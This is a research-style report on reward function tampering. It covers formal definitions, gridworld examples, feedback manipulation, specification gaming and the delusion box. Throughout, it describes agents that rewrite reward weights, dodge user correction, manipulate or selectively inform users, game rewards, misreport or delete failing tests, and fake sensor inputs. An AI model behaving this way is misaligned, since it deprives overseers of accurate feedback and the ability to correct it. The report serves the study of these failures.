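Everitt and Hutter define *intended-RF conditions*, where RF stands for reward function, as the conditions under which an agent's user hopes the implemented reward function will match the intended one, either now or eventually. Typically, the user assumes that the agent will leave alone both the function's source code and the feedback that trains it. An agent *tampers* with its reward function if it influences the function by causing some of these conditions to fail.

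The word "eventually" extends the definition to feedback tampering. A reward model is usually wrong somewhere early in training, and the user relies on later feedback to correct it. A definition that covered only correct reward functions would miss an agent that keeps a faulty one from improving. Because the match may come later, the conditions can cover the correction process as well as the code.

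The user only *hopes* for a match, because the reward function can still be wrong even if every condition holds and nobody has tampered with it. The designers may have overlooked something, or the raters may have made honest mistakes.

Conditions can also be implicit. In the hypothetical city whose AI floods the ballot with its own preferences, the officials probably never wrote down that votes should come from residents, but they relied on that condition and the AI made it false.

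Tampering requires both an influence on the reward function and a broken condition. If an agent pushes a rock into the goal area and the user responds by lowering the weight for rocks, the agent has not tampered, because it influenced its reward function in just the way the user was counting on. An agent that forges a vote has not tampered either if the server discards the vote, because it broke a condition without influencing the function.

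The definition doesn't require the agent to intend to tamper or to gain from it. An agent that accidentally changes its reward settings while exploring has tampered with them even if its reward goes down. Everitt and Hutter treat the gain separately, as the "RF tampering problem", in which an agent may observe more reward by tampering than by doing its task. Leaving out intention also makes the definition easier to apply, because users don't have to distinguish active tampering from a failure to preserve the conditions for feedback, which Kumar and colleagues could not do. Both count as tampering, provided the agent caused the failure.

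The wording is circular because the typical conditions, which are supposed to define tampering, include that the agent "does not tamper with the source code". Reading "tamper" there as "alter" fixes this, and the formal version doesn't have the problem.

### A decision process with a changeable reward function

The formal version is an MDP with a *modifiable implemented reward function*. Observed reward is still $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ and intended reward is still $R(S_t; \Theta_*)$. Everitt and Hutter add a probability distribution for how the implemented function changes from one step to the next:

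$$P(\Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t, \Theta_*, S_t, A_t).$$

The current parameter $\Theta_t$ appears because a reward function usually stays as it is unless something acts on it. The intended parameter $\Theta_*$ appears because a user's corrections depend on what the user wants. The agent influences the reward function through the state $S_t$ and the action $A_t$. The distribution covers both corrections by the user and edits by the agent, without marking the former as legitimate and the latter as illegitimate.

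It also determines how long a change lasts. In the simulated world where Kumar and colleagues stored the reward as the distance between two blocks, the feedback provider moves one of the blocks whenever it writes a new value. If the agent pushes that block, the reward is wrong only until the next write, but if it pushes the other block, every later reading is off. An MDP with a modifiable reward function can represent the brief corruption as a parameter that reverts after one step and the lasting one as a parameter that persists.

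With a learned reward model, the state has to include the stored comparisons so that the next set of weights can be predicted from the present state alone. The model that Christiano and colleagues trained fits all the comparisons collected so far, and its current weights don't record them. An agent that adds a false comparison to the data therefore changes the state first and the parameter afterwards.

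Everitt and Hutter represent the intended-RF conditions as a subset of all state-action pairs. Call the subset $C$. A pair belongs to $C$ if taking that action in that state is consistent with everything the user is relying on. They don't write out the test for tampering as a formula, but it could look like this. The agent tampers at step $t$ if

$$(S_t, A_t) \notin C$$

and, for some action $a$ that the conditions would have allowed in that state,

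$$P(\Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t, \Theta_*, S_t, A_t) \neq P(\Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t, \Theta_*, S_t, a).$$

The first line expresses the broken condition. The inequality expresses the influence, meaning that the reward function is likely to turn out differently than it would have if the agent had kept to the conditions. Because the definition compares actions, it covers the agent that walks around its user. That agent's reward function doesn't change, but it would have changed if the agent had gone to the user.

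This version is too simple in at least two ways. First, an action may affect the reward function long afterwards, for instance when a user remembers a false claim for months, so a fuller test would compare all later parameters, not only the next one. Second, a set of single steps can't directly express a condition about a longer stretch of behaviour, such as "the agent reports to the user at least every 50 steps". To express that, the modeller has to add a counter to the state.

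### One diamond and two rocks

All of this can be applied by hand to the small grid with a user tile and two weight tiles. The agent starts in the top row with a wall on its right and the user's tile directly below. It can leave by stepping onto that tile or by going left and down around it. The weight tiles are in the lower left corner. As before, the weights start the wrong way round, and visiting the user corrects both.

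Everitt and Hutter give this world two intended-RF conditions: the agent does not walk around the user, and it does not visit the weight tiles. "Eventually" matters here because the initial reward function is wrong, and the user hopes it will match the intended one after the agent has come by.

A detour is a path and $C$ contains only single steps, but on this map one step is enough to identify the detour. An agent standing to the left of the user can step right, onto the user, or down, past the user. Leaving the pair "left of the user, step down" out of $C$ excludes the detour. This is a little too broad, since it also excludes the same step by an agent that has already visited the user. But that agent doesn't tamper, because the definition also requires influence, and the agent's weights are correct and would be the same whichever way it stepped.

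Suppose the agent can push every object into the goal area and all three fit. Once the objects are in place, the rewards per step are as follows.

| What the agent does | Weights in force | Objects in the goal area | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user and gathers the diamond | Diamond +1, rock −1 | One diamond | +1 | +1 | None |
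| Walks around the user and gathers the rocks | Diamond −1, rock +1 | Two rocks | +2 | −2 | Not walking around the user |
| Visits the user, flips the rock weight and gathers everything | Diamond +1, rock +1 | One diamond, two rocks | +3 | −1 | Not visiting the weight tiles |

The agent that walks around the user is tampering with feedback, because it blocks the correction that would have fixed its reward function. The agent that flips the rock weight is wireheading, because it accepts the correction and then undoes half of it by changing a parameter directly. Both count as reward function tampering under the definition, because each agent influences the implemented reward function by breaking a condition on the list.

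An agent can also reach the weights in the last row without visiting the user, by stepping once on the diamond tile. This raises the only weight that was still negative. The agent breaks both conditions, so it both wireheads and tampers with feedback.

The size of the agent's gain does not reliably show how much the user loses. Flipping the weight brings the agent more observed reward than avoiding the user does, but it also leaves the user better off than avoiding the user does, because the diamond is in the goal area. In both cases the user would have done better with an agent that stood still and earned 0.

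The gap between observed and intended reward isn't a reliable sign of tampering either. It is 4 per step for both tampering agents, so it doesn't indicate which condition failed. If the map had no user or weight tiles but the starting weights were the same, an agent that gathered the two rocks would still observe +2 while the intended reward was −2. The gap would again be 4, but the programmer's error would account for all of it.

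Some readers will find it odd that the definition can count an agent as tampering even if its weights end up exactly as the user wants them. This happens when the agent walks around the user and then steps once on each weight tile, because it breaks both conditions on the way.

Everitt and Hutter link their example to an implementation in DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, a public collection of small test environments to which the company added rocks and diamonds in August 2019. At each step, the code adds +1 or −1 to the agent's observed reward for each object in the goal area, depending on the switch for that kind of object. It also tracks the intended reward in a hidden score, which ignores the switches and changes by +1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock. An agent in this version can wirehead, but the code has no user tile, so the agent has no correction to avoid, and testing for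 feedback tampering would require adding a user.

### From three problems to two

In August 2019, Everitt and Hutter treated wireheading and feedback tampering as separate problems. That version of the paper had separate sections on agents that change the reward function's source code, agents that influence the process that trains the function, and agents that corrupt its input, each with its own diagrams and remedies. It used "reward function tampering" only for changes to the function itself.

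*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, the blog post by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter that accompanied the paper, made the same distinction. It described an agent that "actively changes the reward function" and, near the end, mentioned tampering with user-provided feedback as one of several other problems the paper covered.

By February 2021, reward function tampering had come to include two of the three problems, wireheading and feedback tampering, while input tampering remained separate. Later work uses this newer division. *Satisfied, Not Solving*, for example, cites the paper for the distinction between tampering with the reward function and tampering with its input.

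Merging the two forms makes awkward cases easier to judge. One is the agent that rewrites its reward function by forging an update from its manufacturer. The 2019 scheme required deciding which section this agent belonged in before analysing it, but under the 2021 definition it counts as tampering because the manufacturer was relying on updates being genuine. Everitt and Hutter seem fairly relaxed about the border between the two forms. They list the grid with the user tile as an example of feedback tampering, although the agent that gets the most reward there flips a weight.

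The merger also allows a single model to cover both. In the 2019 model, actions changed the reward function through an explicit variable for feedback. The 2021 model folds that variable into the update distribution, so every form of tampering becomes a path from an action to a later $\Theta$ and from there to a reward. A result about such paths then applies to both edited code and misled raters. But some of the redesigned agents in the 2021 paper learn from the user's data, so Everitt and Hutter put the variable for that data back into the diagram to analyse them.

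The model represents both kinds of tampering only as different values of $\Theta_{t+1}$, so it loses some information, including who is harmed. If an agent flips a stored weight, the owner can restore it from a backup. But if an agent talks its user into asking for rocks, restoring the reward function won't reverse the change in the user's beliefs.

Detection also differs. Comparing the reward function with a trusted copy would expose the agent that flipped the rock weight, but not the agent that walked around the user, whose weights are still the ones the programmer installed. The comparison is even less useful with online reward modelling, because the weights are supposed to change after each round of feedback. An investigator would need to know what feedback the user would have given without the agent's interference, which isn't recorded in any file. So the merged category is useful for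 deciding whether an agent has tampered, but a security team still needs to treat the two forms separately.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* distinguishes a reward function that measures the wrong thing from interference with how rewards are "computed or observed". This groups edited code with faked observations, whereas the 2021 definition separates them. The paper makes its distinction because a badly specified reward calls for a better specification, while interference calls for a system in which the agent can't control its reward signal.

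### Why an ordinary MDP isn't enough

Adding the reward function to the state of an ordinary MDP doesn't help, because altered code then looks like any other route to high reward. In the grid, the larger state combines the positions of the objects with the two weights:

$$X_t = (S_t, \Theta_t), \qquad r(X_t) = R(S_t; \Theta_t).$$

This is an ordinary MDP. Its reward function $r$ never changes, because the weights are now part of the state. The agent has the same actions, observes the same rewards and has the same best policy as before. But nothing in the model now distinguishes the numbers that record the weights from the numbers that record where a rock is. The user's wishes appear only as the two values that happen to result from stepping on a certain tile.

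To recover the notion of tampering, someone has to specify which part of the state is the reward function. Everitt and Hutter describe an implemented reward function as an object with well-defined input-output behaviour that converts information about the state into a number. A program on a nearby computer clearly fits this description, but a human judge fits it less well, since the same person may score the same answer differently at different times. The choice also gets harder as the state includes more of the world. They suggest that for an agent that acts in the wider world, it may be useful to treat the state of the entire universe as the state of the MDP. The reward function is then a very small part of that state, and nothing in the physics marks it as the reward function.

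The same move can be ordinary play or tampering, depending on this choice. In the video game *Baba Is You*, words in the level spell out some of the rules, and the player can change those rules by pushing the words. Everitt and colleagues borrowed this mechanic for the grid in their 2019 post, where the agent can push a word so that rocks earn reward instead of diamonds. Pushing words is a normal part of the original game, but in the grid it is tampering, because the words represent a reward function and the user wanted diamonds.

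Identifying the reward function still isn't enough, because the same grid can come with different assumptions. Suppose the user meant the user tile as a help desk that the agent may consult or ignore. The tiles, weights and rewards are unchanged, but an agent that walks past the tile now breaks no condition. It gathers rocks because its reward function is wrong, and the user has failed to make sure the function gets corrected.

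Kumar and colleagues developed a different model around the same time, the *corrupt feedback MDP*, which also adds information that an ordinary MDP lacks. At each step, the agent can send a query $K_t$ to whoever gives the feedback. A feedback function $\delta$ produces the true answer, and a corruption function $c$ determines what reaches the agent:

$$D_{t+1} = \delta(S_t, K_t), \qquad \tilde D_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1}).$$

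The feedback may be a reward, a demonstration or advice about an action. The corruption function covers anything that can happen to it on the way, from a hardware fault to a manipulated supervisor. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) uses the model to study agents that could in principle tamper with any piece of information they receive. Much of its analysis assumes a simple form of corruption, in which each state $s$ adds a fixed amount $c_s$ to the true feedback:

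$$c(s, k, d) = d + c_s.$$

An agent then gains by moving to states where $c_s$ is large, whatever the true feedback is there. Even this restricted form prevents standard algorithms from learning the best policy.

The corrupt feedback MDP needs no list of conditions, but it does need an outside standard for what uncorrupted feedback would be. For a personal assistant, Kumar and colleagues define corruption as the difference between what the user reports and the user's idealised preferences, which nobody can observe. In the model, feedback is also accurate until something corrupts it. This fits a reward function that is correct at first and later becomes wrong, but not the grid above, where the function is wrong from the start and the user intends to fix it. The 2021 definition covers that case through the word "eventually".

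For systems in use, the conditions have a practical advantage, because a user can write at least some of them down: the agent doesn't edit the test files, only customers submit ratings, the judge never receives instructions from the model it is judging. An auditor can check each of these without knowing the user's idealised preferences. But the list will have gaps, because a user can easily rely on an assumption for years and notice it only when an agent makes it false. By then, the user and the developer may disagree about whether it was ever a condition.

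## Which kinds of influence break the user's assumptions

Any agent that learns from a user also influences that user. The list of intended-RF conditions has to separate the influence the user relies on from the influence that makes the user's assumptions false. Almost any sensible list rules out forging a vote, but reasonable lists can differ on whether they rule out an agent repairing its own grader or winning an argument with its user.

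### Repairs and questions

Suppose a coding agent's program fails 8 of 100 tests. Five of those tests are faulty and reject correct code, while the other three have found real bugs. The agent reports the five faulty tests, the user removes them, and the score rises from 92% to about 97% (92 of 95). The agent has influenced its reward function and gained from doing so, but it probably hasn't broken any condition. To count this as tampering, the list would have to include "the agent does not comment on its grader", and a user who insisted on that would lose an easy source of corrections. The user does rely on the report being accurate. If the agent calls all eight tests faulty and the user believes it, the score reaches 100% and that condition fails.

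The agent could also delete the five faulty tests without asking. If the user was relying on nobody else editing the tests, this is tampering, even though the remaining tests are closer to the intended reward function. That condition belongs on the list because, without it, the user depends on the agent's judgement about which tests are faulty, when the tests were there to check that judgement.

A ban on all unrequested repairs would be too strict. In their 2019 version, Everitt and Hutter want agents to have an incentive to maintain the user's ability to correct them, for example by repairing a broken communication channel. Such a repair also affects later reward functions. A better condition might let the agent restore the channel but not alter what passes through it. Some cases would still be borderline, such as an agent that adjusts the spam filter on a feedback form.

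Clarifying questions raise a similar problem. An agent that asks "rocks or diamonds?" does so to change its reward function through the answer. Under the condition "the agent does not influence the user's feedback", this would count as tampering, and most online reward modelling would be ruled out too. Users instead need conditions on how the agent asks. A ban on false claims covers the robot that promised its user a luxurious afterlife for choosing rocks, but not another agent that Everitt and Hutter worry about, whose incentive to learn the user's preferences is so strong that it forcefully interrogates the user. That agent has no incentive to bias the answer, so the user needs a separate condition on how it obtains information.

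Even a polite and honest question can affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often form preferences while being asked about them. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment when its results were described in terms of survival rather than mortality, although the probabilities were identical. An agent that chooses the wording therefore has some control over the feedback. A condition could require wording that the user has approved, or require the agent to ask the question both ways, but it can't sensibly require a question that has no effect on the answer.

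### Accidents, absences and changes that gain nothing

A cleaning robot might accidentally unplug the computer running its reward model. The computer then restarts with last month's weights, which lack all the corrections the user has made since. If the user was relying on the latest weights staying in force, the robot has tampered. If the list forbids only deliberate changes, this doesn't count as tampering, even though the user is left with the same outdated reward function.

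Everitt and Hutter's 2019 definition separated accidents from tampering by what initiated the change, but their later definition ignores intention. Ignoring it seems right for diagnosing what went wrong with the reward function, but someone deciding whether to trust a robot again would still want to know whether it meant to cause the change.

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) describes a test for whether an AI system aims for an outcome. The system must have other actions available, be able to recognise the outcome, predict that its action will bring it about, and stand to benefit. The robot doesn't meet this test on its first collision, because it didn't predict the effect. But if last month's weights were more lenient, training may reinforce such collisions, and the robot may at some point start to predict their effect, though an observer would have trouble saying when.

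An agent that stays away from its user can comply with any list that contains only prohibitions. Staying away counts as tampering only if the user relies on the agent to do something, such as visit the user before it starts gathering or report back at intervals. The help-desk version of the grid has no such duty on its list, so the agent there hasn't tampered. Duties take time, and Everitt and Hutter note the need to balance waiting for feedback against "actually getting stuff done". An agent that had to report after every step would be easy to correct but nearly useless.

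An agent can also tamper without increasing its reward. On a map without rocks, suppose the agent steps on the rock tile and flips the weight to +1. Its observed reward stays the same, so an alarm triggered by jumps in reward would not go off. This counts as tampering immediately because it violates the condition "the agent does not visit the weight tiles". A list that forbade only profitable changes would not cover it, and if the user later delivered rocks, the agent would start filling the goal area with them.

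### True arguments and manipulation

Suppose the user wants diamonds, and the agent truthfully says that buyers are paying more for rocks this month. The user checks the prices and asks for rocks, which the agent finds easier to collect. Under the condition "the agent does not try to change what the user wants", this counts as tampering, and ruling it out would deprive the user of useful advice. Under the condition "the agent does not manipulate the user", it probably doesn't count as tampering, but someone has to define manipulation.

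Most accounts contrast manipulation with rational persuasion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing people to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. Rational persuasion uses honest arguments, so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy, whereas rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. The argument about prices counts as rational persuasion under both descriptions.

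Even a true statement might break the user's assumptions if the agent saved it for a moment when the user was exhausted and frightened of going bankrupt. According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), manipulation often exploits emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to get around deliberation. Banning false statements therefore isn't enough, because the agent can also manipulate someone with true ones.

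Researchers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) uses a definition by Susser and colleagues, in which manipulation is intentional and covert and exploits weaknesses in how people decide. It also cites Klenk, who argues that some manipulation isn't covert. Guilt-tripping, for instance, can work on people who know it is happening. The paper concedes that manipulation and rational persuasion are hard to separate in practice, since many conversations contain both. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) finds that possible definitions of manipulation depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm, but that there is no consensus definition and no reliable way to measure manipulation.

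Users who want to detect tampering should probably not put "manipulate" on their list without explaining it, because several accounts of manipulation require intent and the definition of tampering doesn't. A language model may flatter its raters only because training rewarded flattery. Whether such a model intends anything is debatable, but it still breaks the condition that ratings reflect the quality of the answers. A condition about the feedback itself avoids this debate.

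Selective honesty is harder to deal with. Suppose the agent knows ten relevant facts, four of which favour rocks, and mentions only those four. The user reasons well from them and switches to rocks, but would have stayed with diamonds after hearing all ten. A condition against this could require that the agent not choose what to tell the user by its effect on the reward. Checking that condition would require evidence about how the agent selected the facts, because everything the agent said is true.

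### Problems with any list

Users rarely write down all their conditions, so a user who dislikes what an agent has done can claim, perhaps sincerely, to have been relying on it not to do that. Listing the conditions before the agent starts would help settle such disputes, though the list can go out of date. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that any static encoding of values will fit poorly in situations that the AI's own operation creates. Conditions can have the same problem. For example, "only customers submit ratings" becomes unclear once customers have AI assistants that submit ratings for them.

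A list can also be too strict, such as a ban on all influence over feedback, or too loose, such as a ban only on editing the weights, which leaves the city's AI free to flood the ballot. A catch-all rule like "the agent does nothing the user would object to on reflection" avoids both problems in theory, but applying it requires knowing what the user would want on reflection, which is roughly the intended reward function that nobody could write down.

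Finally, a reward function can stay wrong even when every condition holds, for instance because raters honestly prefer long answers to correct ones. Everitt and Hutter leave such misspecification as an open problem, so a finding of "no tampering" is only partly reassuring. "Eventually" also has no deadline, so a user could correct the function for years without getting the match they hoped for.

### When the intended function changes

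All of this assumes there is a fixed intended reward function to match. Everitt and Hutter state this assumption explicitly. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop it in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one of their examples, Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food.

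The list of conditions doesn't settle what the assistant should do, because Alice earlier relied on the assistant to ignore her later feedback and now relies on it to accept that feedback. Either choice breaks a condition she has held.

Carroll and colleagues represent such cases with a *dynamic reward MDP*, or DR-MDP. It has states and actions like an ordinary MDP, plus a set of possible cognitive states $\theta$. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition function

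$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

describes how the AI's action changes both the world and the person. This resembles the update distribution in Everitt and Hutter's model, except that here the person's own standard changes, and the model has no fixed $\Theta_*$ to fall back on.

In their simplest example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. The natural Bob scores being shown conspiracies at −100, and the influenced Bob scores it at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0 and each step counts by Bob's opinion at the time, showing him conspiracies at every one of $H$ steps yields

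$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2).$$

This gives no net gain over two steps and a net gain over three or more. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions and a one-way switch between them. If the person's long-run average reward can be higher after the switch than is possible without it, an AI that maximises moment-by-moment reward will make the switch, given a long enough horizon.

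The natural Bob would never want to see conspiracies, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, and the influenced Bob would always want to see them. No policy is best for both, so Carroll and colleagues call the case *normatively ambiguous*. Most readers will side with the natural Bob. But the same numbers also fit a story in which Bob at first hates practising the violin and later loves it, and in that story the influence may look like good teaching. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure alone may not determine what the AI should do.

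They compare eight answers to the question of whose evaluation should count:

| Notion of alignment | Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It can pay to make the person easier to please, as with Bob |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so converting Bob pays even in a single step |
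| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can lock in early preferences, and the AI may still have a reason to change the person |
| Natural shifts reward | The person's as it would have developed without the AI | The AI cannot help people improve on that development, and bad influence can still pay |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided the AI leaves its natural development unchanged | The AI may be able to do little or nothing |
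| Myopic reward | The person's now, with no thought for later steps | Clickbait still pays, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the AI may still move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | That of every state the person could reach | Inaction may be the only acceptable policy |

The most surprising fault is in the initial-reward approach, where an agent can have a reason to change the user's preferences even though it ignores all later ones. Carroll and colleagues adapt a counterexample from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. His assistant can motivate him to become one, but once he is a poet he hates it. By his initial preferences, the assistant should make him a poet and keep him at it, even though he then scores every step at −10.

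The initial standard also causes trouble if Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences. Under this standard, the AI should convert him again if he drifts back to his natural state. Retraining the reward model from time to time may not help, because the converted Bob will ask to stay as he is. This is a problem for a definition that relies on later feedback to correct the reward function, because the agent may have shaped the person giving that feedback.

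ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, tries to avoid taking sides. It accepts a policy $\pi$ only if every reachable version of the person rates it at least as highly as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta.$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward measured by the standard $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks a Pareto-optimal one, meaning that any other passing policy that is better for one version of the person is worse for another. An AI tutor could pass if the pupil would approve of the lessons both before and after taking them. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only policy that passes.

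These are toy examples with made-up rewards, and the AI knows exactly how each person will change. They show that each notion fails in at least one case, but not how often it fails with real users. But Carroll and colleagues argue that existing methods resemble some of the flawed notions. Training a recommender system to maximise clicks is close to optimising real-time reward, and training a language model on people's ratings of finished answers is close to optimising final reward.

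Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. They consider influence on preferences "neither bad nor avoidable" and want to place limits on it. An AI should pursue a person's well-being subject to constraints, which they call meta-preferences. One is that a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values should not come into persistent conflict. Another is that the person should endorse what happened when looking back. If $\tau$ is the whole course of events and $\theta_T$ the person's preferences at the end, the second constraint is

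$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \leq \varepsilon_{\text{refl}},$$

where $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures dissatisfaction in hindsight and $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ is the amount allowed.

On its own, this constraint has the same weakness as final reward, because Bob the conspiracy theorist is perfectly satisfied in hindsight. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit how far an AI can shift a person's preferences or beliefs, which could protect Bob. But such a limit would block a good teacher as well as a manipulator, and someone would have to decide where to set it.

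How a person's mind changed may matter more than how much it changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that alignment requires understanding the mechanism behind each shift in a person's moral preferences. The AI should follow the later preferences if the person changed their mind by coming to well-formed ones, though it might be right to ignore a shift that has an illegitimate cause. This distinction fits the list of conditions fairly well, because a user can rely on "my views change only through information I have had a chance to check" without knowing in advance what those views will be.

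Preferences can also change without anyone being persuaded. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) is about populations, whose values shift between generations and with circumstances. When the user is a company, its intended reward function may change because half the staff have left. An agent that keeps following the old function hasn't tampered unless it also prevented the new staff from correcting it.

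### A standard from outside the agent

One could object that a definition this dependent on a list only shifts the disagreement to what belongs on the list. Two companies with different lists could examine identical logs of the same agent and reach opposite verdicts.

The alternatives need an outside standard too. *Defining AI wireheading*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines wireheading without using a list. An agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards a goal, it manipulates a narrow channel meant to measure progress towards that goal, so that the channel no longer measures that progress. This covers both editing the reward counter and threatening the people who set the reward. But the definition depends on what the goal is. According to the post, if the designers only want the highest score in a contest and don't care how the agent gets it, then no way of getting that score is wireheading.

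Carroll and colleagues' measure of influence is closer to neutral. An AI influences a person's reward function if that function develops differently than it would have if the AI had done nothing. The measure requires no goal or list, but it doesn't distinguish a good argument from a false memory, so someone still has to decide which influence is acceptable. Someone also has to decide what "doing nothing" means for an assistant that a person already talks to every day, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge is difficult.

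So the reply to the objection succeeds, at least against these rivals. A list can still be bad, but people can argue about it and amend it before the agent starts. If the user's views may change after that, the list should also specify who can amend it later. Otherwise an agent could persuade its user to drop a condition and then do what the condition had ruled out.

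## How tampering differs from exploiting a bad reward function and from faking its inputs

An agent can collect reward it hasn't earned without tampering with its reward function. It can exploit a flaw in the existing function, which is *reward gaming*, or give the function false information about the world, which is *input tampering*. Both differ from reward function tampering in what the agent changes.

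The formulas so far have let the reward function read the state directly. A real one reads a camera image, a log or the text of an answer. Everitt and Hutter therefore add an observation $O_t$ and a second parameter, $\Theta^O_t$, which describes how the world shows up in that observation:

$$O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^O_t), \qquad R_t = R(O_t; \Theta_t).$$

An agent tampers with its reward function by influencing $\Theta_t$ and with the function's input by influencing $\Theta^O_t$. An agent that games its reward function influences neither parameter and instead brings about a state that scores better than it should.

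### Exploiting the function as it is

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that steered a boat in the video game Coast Runners. Its designers wanted it to finish the race quickly and gave it extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course. The agent instead went in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. The designers had rewarded the wrong thing, but their scoring code was unchanged and had correct information about which blocks the boat hit.

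A better reward function fixes gaming, though finding one can take several attempts. The 2019 version of Everitt and Hutter's paper gives the example of an elevator. If the elevator is rewarded for short waiting times, it picks people up promptly but never lets them out. If travel time counts too, it serves the lower floors well but ignores the upper ones when it is busy. Squaring each person's total time helps because it penalizes long delays more heavily. Two people who spend 1 and 9 minutes have the same total as two who spend 5 minutes each, but the squares add up to 82 for the first pair and 50 for the second. Preventing changes to the elevator's code would not have fixed any of these problems.

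Gaming can look a lot like good work. AlphaGo's 37th move in a Go game against Lee Sedol surprised experts and turned out to be pivotal. A robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one was rewarded based on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over. Krakovna and colleagues put both on one spectrum and say there is no objective way to separate them. That seems right if one looks only at the agent and its reward. Identifying gaming also requires some view of the intended reward function. AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win, but the arm's designers didn't want an upside-down block.

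### Faking what the function sees

In a third version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent and its reward function share a view of only the four tiles to the agent's upper right. The function counts the diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. The agent can step on a special tile to add a fake diamond to its view, and the fake stays there wherever the agent goes, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The function still counts the diamonds in its view correctly, so an agent with four fakes in place can walk to the goal area and observe a reward of up to 4, although the map contains only one real diamond.

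An agent also changes what its camera shows when it turns its head, and users expect that. Everitt and Hutter therefore define input tampering as changing the relationship between the observation and the task-relevant features of the world beyond its intended range of variation. They specify "task-relevant" because a camera with a photograph in front of it still shows the photograph, but the image is no longer linked to the diamonds.

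When the agent and the reward function share a camera, faking the camera's input also blocks the agent's own view, so the agent would benefit from memorising the route to the goal area first. If they have separate cameras, the agent can fake the reward function's input and still see.

Everitt and Hutter call input tampering a specific variety of gaming, since a function that rewards pictures of diamonds without checking that the diamonds are real is badly specified. A separate name is still useful because the best fix may be to a sensor rather than to the reward function. In one of their hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and it stops driving. Its owner would probably fix the receiver before rewriting the reward function.

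### The delusion box

The best-known formal model of an agent that falsifies what it perceives dates from 2011. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a *delusion box* between an agent and the rest of its world. At each step, the world produces an observation $o^e_t$. The agent chooses an ordinary action and also a program $d_t$ for the box, and then receives

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

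At the start, the box passes everything on unchanged. The agents are idealised planners with unlimited computing power, and they have explored enough to suspect that the box exists. Ring and Orseau compare four kinds of agent, each of which values something different.

The reinforcement-learning agent maximises a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of the observation, so it programs the box to write 1 every time. Let $P$ be its confidence that there is a box and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is then worth more than $P$ per step. Not using it is worth less than $P \bar r + (1 - P)$, on the generous assumption that in a world without a box the agent would get a perfect score. The agent turns to the box, at the latest, when

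$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

For an agent that expects 0.5 without the box, the threshold is 67%, and for one that expects 0.9 it is 91%.

The goal-seeking agent gets a single reward when its observations indicate that it has reached its goal, and the reward halves with every step of delay. If the real route takes 10 steps and the box could produce the right observations in 3, the agent uses the box when it thinks the probability that the box exists is above $2^{3-10}$, which is less than 1%.

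The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 for each observation it predicts correctly, so it sets the box to produce monotonous observations. The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many theories of its world as possible. It has no lasting use for the box because it learns little from a signal it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version that plans with a correct model of its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

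The delusion box involves input tampering for only some of these agents, although Everitt and Hutter treat it as an earlier name for that problem. The reinforcement-learning agent overwrites the finished reward, regardless of the information used to compute it, which this report calls wireheading. The goal-seeking agent does fake an input, because its success is judged from its observations. To do so, it must blind itself, whereas the reinforcement-learning agent can replace the reward and leave its other observations intact.

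*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes computing utility from the agent's model of the world. This requires an accurate model, but the paper points out that an agent without one would have simpler problems than wireheading and might, for instance, mistake a pistol for a hair dryer.

### Where the function ends and its input begins

In the grid, the designer decides what counts as the reward function and what counts as its input. For real systems, Everitt and Hutter's criterion is that an implemented reward function takes a definite string of bits, and anyone with access to it can query it at will. The map from the world to that string takes a state of the world as input and is harder to query. For example, designers can give a mathematics checker a thousand invented answers and see how it scores each one. To learn what a factory camera would show if all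 the boxes were in place, they would have to move the boxes or build a good simulation.

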